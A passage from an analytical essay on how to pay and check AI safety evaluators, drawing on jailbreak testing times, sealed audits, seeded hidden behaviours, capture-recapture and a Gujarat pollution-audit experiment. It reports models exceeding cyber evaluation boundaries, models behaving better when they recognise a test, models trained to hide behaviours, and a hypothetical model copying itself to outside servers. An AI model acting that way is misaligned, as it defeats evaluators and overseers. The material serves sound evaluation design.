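More searching can also put other people's systems at risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Some of these evaluations use models with weaker safeguards to measure what they can do. Neither the evaluator's fee nor its hours reflect the risk to other people's systems.

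### How long experts take to find failures

The most useful public figures on testing time come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. It took them 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

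The same number of hours can therefore be enough to test one system and too few for another. Suppose these two times were typical and an expert was equally likely to succeed at any moment. One hour of testing would then find the failure in the first system almost every time, but in the second only about 13% of the time. Eight hours would raise the second figure to about 68%. Two observations are too few to establish such rates, but they show how quickly an agreed testing period can become too short as safeguards improve.

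Testing time also depends on what counts as a failure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives 5 hours for requests related to biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses, and finds little relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. An evaluator whose pass criterion covers only biological misuse would therefore test the part of the system that the developer has probably defended best.

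Experts have still jailbroken later models within a day. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, the institute often needed only hours in each round of testing, though it had the same privileged view of OpenAI's filters as the private testers, and also had the exact wording of the company's policies.

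Computer time doesn't seem to substitute for this expertise. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack they found succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened its defenses. UK AISI's experts still kept finding other attacks that left the model's hacking abilities intact.

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its experts can start each search nearly certain that there is one to find. They are like the evaluator that starts at 0.95, whose effort is easy to sustain for the first few rounds. Evaluators looking for covert sabotage by a model have no comparable record of success to sustain their effort.

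Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that 1,700 cumulative hours of red-teaming had not produced a universal jailbreak for a new system. If every hour was equally likely to produce one, an average of less than about 570 hours per jailbreak is implausible at the usual 95% level of confidence. But the total doesn't show how much of that time went into new kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the internal and external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, as "rigorous" but gives no hours for it, which makes even this kind of estimate difficult.

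These figures measure the time to a first failure, or the time spent without finding one. Nobody seems to have published a curve of how many failures evaluators find in one AI system as testing continues, which would show how quickly new failures become harder to find. Such data may exist in private, because the UK AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

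The nearest public substitute is a study of AI models searching for bugs in ordinary software. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on 12 parts of Windows and tracked their discoveries as they used up their budgets. The best model found 116 unique bugs, the next best 56, and the weakest only 4. Across the 84 searches, the number of bugs found had almost no relation to how many of the program's functions a model had inspected (rank correlation −0.04) and a weak relation to how many times it ran tests on a virtual machine (correlation 0.29).

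## Can a fixed pass criterion be trusted, and how do developers respond to it?

The calculations so far assume that the commissioning party will keep its promise. In the two-round example, once the provider has worked hard and delivered an acceptable first solution, the client would do better in 80% of cases to break its promise and ask for another. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best once other people have acted on it.

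A provider that foresees this works less hard. If t is the chance that the client gives in when tempted, early success is worth 3 − 0.32 × t to the provider. The provider works hard in the first round only if that value is above about 2.91, which requires t to be below about 28%. If the provider is sure that the client will break its promise whenever tempted, the promise has no effect, and the client earns 3.58 instead of 4.20.

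When an evaluator searches for failures, a developer may be more tempted to change the pass criterion. Suppose a system fails if an attack works on most of the test requests, and the evaluator finds an attack that works on 55% of them. A developer facing months of delay can argue that the attack takes too much skill to count, or that the requests were unrealistic. Some of these arguments may be right, so bad faith is hard to prove.

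If the evaluator puts the chance that the developer will agree that a qualifying failure qualifies at h, the smallest reward that makes a careful search worthwhile rises from 9.7 to 9.7 / h, or 19.4 if h is 0.5. The developer's refusal matters less to an evaluator that works mainly for its reputation, provided that it can publish the finding even if the developer rejects it.

### A pledge that Anthropic could revise

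Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer can revise a promise about its own thresholds. It is a company policy, not a contract with an evaluator, but test results could trigger its obligations. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

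Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own, and its published safety goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards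 alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe.

The ambiguity matters most for pass criteria, because a threshold can bind a company only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic says that it introduced the relevant safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, and that the burden was reasonable. The pledge it gave up was potentially much more burdensome. Evaluators should probably expect other developers to act similarly, since less burdensome promises are easier to keep.

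Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it didn't change the criteria after a failed test. But some models had already come close to thresholds, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company abandoned a rule because it was a bad rule or because it was about to become inconvenient.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic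 was binding itself "to the mast".

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did exactly that, though he excludes Karnofsky from this claim. Both accounts can be true. An evaluator that relied on conversations with staff would have trusted the pledge too much, whereas reading the small print would have led it to discount the pledge from the start.

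### How applicants respond to an approval standard

In most economic models of announced standards, a regulator sets a rule for approval, and an applicant that wants to pass decides how much effort to make. These models therefore fit a developer testing or preparing its own system better than an independent evaluator looking for faults in it.

*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a drug company that pays for its own trials and can quit at any time. The regulator sees all the results but can't pay the company, and it commits in advance to a rule for which results lead to approval. A fixed bar would be best if the regulator ran the trials itself. But the company may quit after bad early results, when the regulator would still like to learn more.

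As a simplified example, suppose each trial is equally likely to raise or lower a drug's score by one point, and approval is worth ten times the cost of a trial to the company. The company will continue as long as the score is no more than two points below the bar. If the score starts at 0 and the bar is at 2, the company gives up after one bad trial because it is three points short. If the regulator lowers the bar to 1, the company is only two points short and runs another trial.

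McClellan proves that the best rule keeps the approval standard fixed until the company is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the company going. The standard never rises again, and if the evidence becomes bad enough, the regulator rejects the drug. The disadvantage is that drugs approved after long testing are more likely to be bad than those approved quickly.

A regulator can commit in advance to a falling bar by announcing when the bar will fall. In this version of the model, it doesn't need to commit, because the same outcome can arise without a commitment. It does need to commit when the company has private information about its drug. The regulator may then offer optimistic companies a fast track, with a low bar that jumps up if early results are poor. The threat of the higher bar discourages pessimistic companies from claiming to be optimistic. But the regulator would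 later prefer not to raise the bar so far, so the threat works only if the regulator is bound to carry it out.

An AI developer can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation and still release its system, whereas a drug company that quits the approval process can't sell its drug. The party commissioning an AI evaluation therefore has less room to be strict if it wants the developer to stay.

An announced standard also affects who applies. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a drug company chooses whether to run a trial and how large to make it, and the standard for approval is a p-value threshold. At the usual threshold of 5%, a drug that is no better than existing treatments passes by luck one time in 20, so a $10 million trial of it would be worth running if approval would bring in more than $200 million. A looser threshold attracts weaker products, while a stricter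 one can also drive away good products with small markets.

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) explains why a principal may want to commit to a strict bar. Applicants differ in quality, and better ones can earn high scores more easily. In one example, quality is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the principal gains θ − 11 from approving an applicant of quality θ, so it wants to approve only applicants above 11. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and aiming for a score of e lowers the applicant's payoff by e/θ. If scores contain almost no noise, an applicant of quality θ is willing to aim for any bar up to θ.

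A bar of 11 would then select exactly the right applicants. But once applicants have done the work, a score just below 11 most likely comes from a good applicant who was unlucky, so the principal is tempted to accept it. Slightly worse applicants foresee this and aim for the lower score. Si and Zhou's formulas imply that the bar ends up at about 7.8 when the principal can't commit to one in advance. The principal's average payoff per applicant is then about 0.28, compared with 0.80 if it can commit to 11.

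If a principal can't commit to a bar and scores are already fairly precise, making them more precise can hurt the principal, because mediocre applicants become surer that their effort will succeed. With a binding bar, greater precision always helps (Proposition 8). Competition can partly replace commitment, because a principal with one place for two applicants takes the one with the higher score. This helps little in AI safety, where the safer of two systems may still be dangerous.

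Effort in this model raises an applicant's score without improving its quality, like cramming for an exam. The result therefore supports holding firm when a developer narrowly misses a safety standard. It doesn't show that an evaluator will search harder, since nobody in the model searches for faults.

### Training for the test

The main argument against publishing a test is that developers can prepare for it. They can train a model on similar tasks, or submit whichever version happens to pass. If a developer has five unacceptable versions, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a noisy test, at least one will pass about 67% of the time.

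In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyze a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer decides what to train for, while the evaluator decides only how to select the test tasks, so the game doesn't cover the evaluator's effort. The evaluator knows some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to improve at anything else.

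If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, the developer does best to train for every task it thinks might come up, with more weight on the likelier ones. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer thinks the evaluator might know them. The benefit of secrecy depends heavily on what the developer expects. A developer that expects only jailbreak tests has no reason to prepare for tests of covert sabotage, however well the evaluator keeps the task secret.

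A score from a single task is very noisy. Drawing k tasks in each round reduces the variance of the average score from σ² to about σ²/k. But the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator likes to test. If the evaluator never broadens its selection, the loss to society from the developer's specialization after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, this guarantee is empty once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. With 400 tasks, that takes 134 rounds if the evaluator draws one task at a time, but only five rounds if it draws 32.

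The evaluator can counter this by regularly adding tasks in areas it has neglected. Let ρ be the share of its selection that it renews each round. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing k to minimize the sum of the score's variance and a measure of long-run misalignment, k / (ρN + k). The table applies this rule to 400 tasks, with ρ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 between task scores.

| Tasks drawn per round | Variance of the score | Misalignment | Sum |
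|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

Three or four tasks per round work best here, but the rule gives noise and misalignment equal weight. An average over three tasks has a standard error of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large for deciding whether to release a dangerous system. A regulator would probably want more tasks and would have to renew them faster.

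Truong and colleagues also ran simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. The simulated evaluator knew only tasks that drew on four of eight skills. A well-informed developer came close to the best balance of skills for society when the tests were secret, but not when the evaluator published them, however many tasks it included. No real developer took part, and actual companies may be slower to exploit what they learn.

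### Publishing the rule but not the items

Most of this argument applies to the test items, not to the rule for judging the results. A commissioning party could announce that a system fails if a single attack works on more than half of 200 requests for help with biological weapons, and that a failure delays release by at least three months. If the developer hasn't seen the 200 requests, it has to prepare by making the system resist such requests in general, which is the purpose of the test.

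Keeping the test items secret from the developer takes some care. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber requests. An evaluator that writes its own items usually still has to run them on the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to record them. The contract would have to restrict who can read those records, and the evaluator would need new items for the next round. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check whether the items were good, although the evaluator can publish them once they are no longer in use.

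A digital seal can later prove that nobody changed a secret document. Before testing, the document's owner computes a short code from the document and a random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the owner releases the document and the number, anyone can check that they produce the same code.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses such a seal to hide from an AI system which of its actions an auditor will check. The auditor chooses a random sample of future tasks in real use, seals the list before the first task arrives, and judges the outcomes later. This prevents the system from behaving better only when it recognizes a test. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time, recognizes 80% of ordinary test cases, and fails 75% less often on those. Its measured failure rate is then only 4%, so it would appear to meet a limit of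 5%. The evidence for the sealed audit consists of proofs and simulations, without any tests on real AI systems.

The same technique could seal a pass criterion. But a developer that writes the criterion already knows it, so hiding it from the developer makes sense only if a regulator, an insurer or a common fund writes it. A dishonest party could also seal five criteria and later reveal only the most convenient one. And an evaluator that doesn't know the criterion may spend its time on faults that don't count, so it would be better to tell the evaluator and hide the criterion only from the developer.

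### Making the promise hold

A commissioning party that deposits its criterion with a regulator before testing can't choose between several sealed versions later. Drug companies similarly register trials in advance, and McClellan relies on this practice to justify assuming that the regulator sees all the results.

Depositing a pass criterion lets outsiders see when it changes but doesn't prevent the change. Anthropic publishes old versions of its scaling policy alongside documents that mark the changes. The July 2026 edition lists four revisions after version 3.0, all made in less than five months. A regulator that held the deposit would need the power to enforce the original criterion, or at least to apply any new version only to later evaluations.

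A developer can also leave a criterion as written but deny that a finding meets it. An outside adjudicator can settle such disputes, and is especially useful when the criterion is vague. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. It acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which ones are adequate. The adjudicator has to be independent because, as deVadoss warns, a company that controls how outcomes are judged can corrupt even a sealed audit.

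If an adjudicator raises the evaluator's confidence that a qualifying failure will count from 50% to 90%, the reward needed for a careful search falls from 19.4 to about 10.8. This saves money for a commissioning party that always meant to keep its promise, since it would have paid the full reward every time.

A fixed criterion can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw. If the contract covered only biological misuse and the evaluator discovered that the model copies itself to outside servers, the model would still pass. An escape clause allows the commissioning party to depart from the criterion then. The clause adds protection if it only lets that party block a model that has passed, but it greatly weakens the original promise if it also lets them release one that has failed.

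The warning Karnofsky cites from earlier versions of Anthropic's policy could only loosen the company's obligations, depending on what competitors did. Version 3.0 reverses this condition, so some of Anthropic's commitments now apply only when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standard.

Even a protective escape clause can reduce the evaluator's effort if the commissioning party can use it to demand more work after a qualifying failure, because the evaluator again has no fixed stopping point. The contract can avoid this by separating the evaluator's reward from the decision about the system, so that a finding that meets the original criterion would earn the reward whatever that decision is. The adjudicator could also count an unforeseen danger as a qualifying failure if it is at least as severe as the failures in the contract.

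## Which checks reveal how hard an evaluator looked?

With a binding pass criterion, the evaluator knows in advance which findings will count, but the commissioning party still can't tell from a clean report whether the search was careful. To find out, it needs something to compare the report with, such as failures it planted itself or a second evaluator's findings.

### Seeded failures

A commissioning party can plant known failures in a copy of the system, keep the list secret, and count how many the evaluator reports. Suppose it plants 20, and the evaluator finds 15 of them (75%) along with 6 real failures. If the evaluator was equally good at finding real failures, those 6 are 75% of the total, so the system has 6 / 0.75 = 8 real failures, and 2 are still hidden.

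Twenty seeded failures give only a rough estimate. An evaluator with a true detection rate between about 51% and 91% could plausibly have found 15 of them. The number of real failures could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 12, and allowing for luck in finding the real ones would widen that range.

The method is most useful when the evaluator reports no real failures. Suppose the commissioning party again starts with a 0.3 probability of a qualifying failure. If the evaluator finds 15 of 20 seeded failures and nothing else, that probability should fall to about 0.10. If it finds only 3, the probability should fall only slightly, to about 0.27.

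These calculations assume that planted and real failures are equally easy to find. The table shows how the first estimate changes if real failures are harder to find.

| Chance of finding a real failure, compared with a planted one | Detection rate for real failures | Estimated real failures | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 75% | 8 | 2 |
| Half | 37.5% | 16 | 10 |
| A quarter | 18.75% | 32 | 26 |

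Real failures probably are harder on average, because people can plant only the failures they have thought of.

How a failure is planted also affects how hard it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. Audits succeeded more often when models had learned the behavior from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. A commissioning party could therefore make the same evaluator look more or less diligent by changing the training method.

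Planted failures don't always occur reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria registered in advance. One criterion required a model to show its hidden behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An evaluator that found the behavior in exactly those 7 would have scored 54%, even though it had missed nothing that reliably occurred. The commissioning party therefore has to confirm that its planted failures work before it counts a miss against an evaluator.

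Even seeded failures of the same kind can differ in how hard they are to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model used only queries to look for planted flaws in models that predict death or dependency. For eight of the flaws, the researchers had reversed the effect of one patient characteristic, such as age. In each of three runs, the auditor found the same seven and missed the eighth. The missed flaw affected the predictions for 18% of patients but typically changed their predicted odds by a factor of only about 1.8. One of the flaws it always found affected just 1% of patients but changed their predicted odds by a factor of about 47. A separate audit script found all eight. An evaluator's score therefore depends on which failures are seeded, and repeated runs add little when they all miss the same one.

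Planting many failures can distort the result too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in files with different numbers of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, 55% in files with three and 39% in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. A human evaluator might do the same, so 20 planted failures in one system could lower the detection rate they are supposed to measure. Spreading them over several copies of the system would reduce this problem.

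An evaluator can defeat a test that uses seeded failures by learning to recognize them, for example by comparing the altered system with an earlier version, and then searching only for those. A developer that wants a reassuring report can choose failures that are easy to find or leak the list. Someone else should therefore choose the failures, although usually only the developer can train them into the model. The developer also has to remove them before release, so the evaluator will have tested a slightly different system from the one people use.

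A low score on seeded failures can reflect poor access or skill as well as low effort. To tell these apart, the commissioning party could first give the evaluator an announced test under the same conditions. If the evaluator finds 80% of the seeded failures in the announced test and 40% of similar ones in a later, unannounced test, the drop is probably due to reduced effort.

### Two independent evaluators

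Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two evaluators who search the same system separately. Suppose evaluator A finds 10 failures and evaluator B finds 8, with 4 in common. B has found 4 of A's 10, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the failures in the system, its 8 findings imply a total of 20. In general, the estimate is

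total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common

The two evaluators have found 14 different failures between them, so about 6 are still hidden. The overlap also gives a detection rate for each evaluator. A found 4 of B's 8 failures, or 50%, and B found 4 of A's 10, or 40%. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared failure changes the estimated total considerably. An overlap of 3 would give about 27, and an overlap of 5 would give 16.

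The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find a failure if A has found it. Evaluators who share methods violate this assumption, because they find the same failures and miss the same ones. Suppose the system has 40 failures, but both evaluators rely on a public collection of attacks that can expose only 20 of them. A finds 10 of those 20 and B finds 8, so on average they have 4 findings in common. The estimate is again 20, and the other 20 failures don't affect it.

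Shared methods can make careless work look thorough. If both evaluators run the same ten well-known attacks and stop, they will report nearly identical findings, and the formula will imply that each found almost everything. The same happens if they copy from each other. If they instead divide the work, with one testing for biological misuse and the other for cyberattacks, their findings will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be far too high.

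Somebody also has to decide when two findings are the same. Two prompts that exploit one weakness may look like separate failures, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If neither evaluator finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Capture-recapture can therefore estimate how many failures remain after a productive search, but it can't show whether to trust two clean reports.

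### Paying for a second opinion only when it is needed

Two full searches cost about twice as much as one, so a commissioning party may prefer to order the second only if the first result looks suspicious. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, analyzes contracts in which the first result determines whether there is a second check. In its example, a client pays an AI provider to write code but can't see which model it uses. The client announces in advance which first results will lead to an inspection and what it will pay in each case. The provider then chooses a cheap or an expensive model. The client gets a first signal almost for free by checking whether the code compiles, and can pay an expert to inspect the code for a more informative second signal.

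The hidden action in this model is the quality of a service, not how hard someone searches for safety failures. A better AI model tends to produce better code every time, but a careful safety search produces a different result from a careless one only if there are failures to find.

Garbuz and colleagues show that the cost of inspection can cancel out the gain from cooperation. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the client's first signal is the same for both. The client has to spend 1 on inspection to know whether to pay. If the work is good, the client also pays the provider 1. The inspection has then used up the gain of 1 from cooperation, and the client does no better than if it had ordered no work.

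They also prove that if the provider has n possible actions, then under some optimal contract the client inspects after at most n − 1 of the possible first signals. If the provider chooses only between careful and careless work, one such signal is enough. The problem becomes much harder when there are many ways to cut corners. In one of their proofs, the client can detect each shortcut only by inspecting after one of two particular signals, so the client has to choose enough signals to cover every shortcut. No known method quickly finds the cheapest such set when there are many shortcuts.

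*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to benchmark data on real AI systems. In one case, a provider could answer questions with any of three OpenAI models. The free check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly check was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, only short answers got the costly check. This left the client 14% better off than the best contract without the option of a second check.

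In their other case, the provider fixed software bugs, and the client ran two tests and could pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the client did best to order them after two passes. When they cost more, it did best to order them after two failures, and when they were very expensive, it did best never to order them. So which results are worth testing further depends partly on what the extra tests cost. These are calculations from existing data, and no provider worked under the contracts.

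In a safety search, the commissioning party can plant failures and order a second opinion if the evaluator finds too few of them. This distinguishes careful from careless searches better than ordering one after a clean report, because both kinds of search usually come back clean. Suppose the party plants five failures, and a careful evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each one, compared with 25% for a careless evaluator. If the party orders a second opinion whenever the evaluator finds two or fewer, it will do so after about 6% of careful searches and 90% of careless ones.

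A second search is informative about the first evaluator's effort mainly when it finds a failure. Suppose a first evaluator, equally likely to be careful or careless, reports a clean result, and a careful second evaluator then searches independently. If the second evaluator finds a qualifying failure, the chance that the first was careless rises to about 79%. If it finds nothing, that chance is about 51%, close to the initial 50%.

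The second evaluator should also search before reading the first one's report. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026, preliminary draft) studies an analyst whose report later reviewers can overturn. Suppose careful work raises the chance that the first report is right by Δ, a correct report survives review with probability S, and review corrects a wrong one with probability R. Careful work then adds Δ × (S − R) to the chance that the final verdict is right, and Δ × (S + R − 1) to the chance that the first and final verdicts agree.

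If Δ is 0.2 and reviewers are good, with S = 0.95 and R = 0.8, careful work raises the chance of a correct final verdict by only 3 percentage points, because the reviewers would have corrected most mistakes anyway. It raises the chance that the first and final verdicts agree by 15 points. If reviewers copy the first report, S is 1 and R is 0, so the verdicts always agree, however careless the analyst was. Ye adds that a principal who can verify both the truth and the original report can compare them directly, without using the later review to judge the analyst's effort. Seeded failures allow this comparison, but only for the failures on the list.

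### Activity logs and repeat checks

AI evaluators usually work through a computer interface, so it is easy to log every prompt and reply with its time. The log shows whether the evaluator ran the tests it describes and when it last tried a new kind of attack. It is much weaker evidence of a good search, since wider coverage was only weakly associated with more discoveries in the study of Windows bugs. An evaluator that knows someone will read its log can also fill it by having a script send reworded prompts all night, whereas an hour spent thinking of a better attack would appear as inactivity.

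Logs can also take more work to read than to make, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found. A developer that reads the log learns the evaluator's methods and can prepare for them next time, so it is probably better for an outside body to keep the log.

With a log, a checker can also repeat a random sample of the tests. If an evaluator invented or botched 10% of its results, repeating 20 tests has an 88% chance of exposing at least one bad result, and repeating 50 has a 99.5% chance. These odds hold only if a sound test gives the same result when repeated. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and developers update their systems, so the checker needs a saved copy of the system and several attempts at each test.

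Repeat checks expose false or sloppy results but not the tests an evaluator never tried, so an evaluator that honestly ran 500 easy attacks would pass every repeat check.

Garbuz and colleagues find that their model of random checks has no best contract, because the client can always save money by inspecting less often and offering a larger reward. Suppose a client inspects 20% of the work and pays 1,000 when an inspection goes well. If it inspects 10% and pays 2,000 instead, with small adjustments to the other payments, the provider's incentives stay the same but the client spends half as much on inspections. It can then repeat the change indefinitely. Few real providers would accept such terms, and few clients could afford the reward. One remedy in the paper is to let inspections reduce the payment but never increase it.

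### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such checks change auditors' behavior comes from a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay their own auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

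Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that these reports were unreliable. Plants under this system paid on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At those prices, auditors can't always have taken the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most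 accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also made unannounced repeat checks at plants under the old system. They could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particulates at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
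| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, whereas independent readings showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported less compliance at plants in the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better firms joining the new system.

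Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. A few extremely high readings at plants in the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the behavior of the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above.

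Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. The new rules also require checks of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

The experiment measured truthful reporting directly but effort only indirectly, because a false reading can come from an auditor who measured the pollution and lied or from one who never measured it. The low prices suggest that many auditors didn't measure. Independent readings were also very low more often than auditors' readings, which suggests the same thing. An auditor who lies to please a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but one who hasn't measured has to invent a number, and a number just under the limit attracts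 little attention.

The auditors' effort probably rose, because they could hardly have matched the repeat checks more closely without taking more real measurements. But the researchers didn't record how long the auditors worked or how many samples they took. A standard pollution reading also takes far less ingenuity than a new attack on an AI system.

The experiment also can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in that system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. Auditors could take higher pay without improving their work if there were no repeat checks, and they could still win business by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

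Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers introduced accuracy pay for all the auditors in the new system at once. They had also applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so the jump may partly reflect feedback on earlier results.

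Parts of the package would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. Random assignment would have a small pool to draw from, because few outside groups can test the most advanced AI systems. The Gujarat sample had 42 active audit firms in the first year. Learning a developer's internal systems also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when an auditor has to get to know a complex client.

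Repeat checks worked well in Gujarat because anyone with the right equipment could take the same reading again. A search for unknown failures has no reading to repeat, so seeded failures matter more. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that recommends a similar test, in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports it. They considered repeat checks a good substitute because pollution varies on its own.

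Both systems in the experiment used the same pass criterion, legal limits that were fixed and public. Under the old system, auditors used those limits mainly to decide which numbers to make up.

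## How should an evaluator be paid when effort is hidden?

A commissioning party can pay an evaluator for its time, for a clean result, for each failure it finds, or for a report that later events confirm. The table compares these payments in the running example, where the chance that a failure exists is 0.3. A careful search costs 2 and finds an existing failure 80% of the time, while a careless search costs 0.4 and finds one 25% of the time.

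| Payment | Evaluator's expected profit if careful | If careless |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 3 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 for a clean result | 0.28 | 2.38 |
| 12 for a qualifying failure | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 12 for a report that proves correct | 9.28 | 8.90 |

Evaluators will readily accept a flat fee, since they know what they will earn. The fee gives them no reason to lie, but also no financial reason to search carefully. A fee for the whole job rewards them for finishing early, while a daily rate rewards them for dragging the job out.

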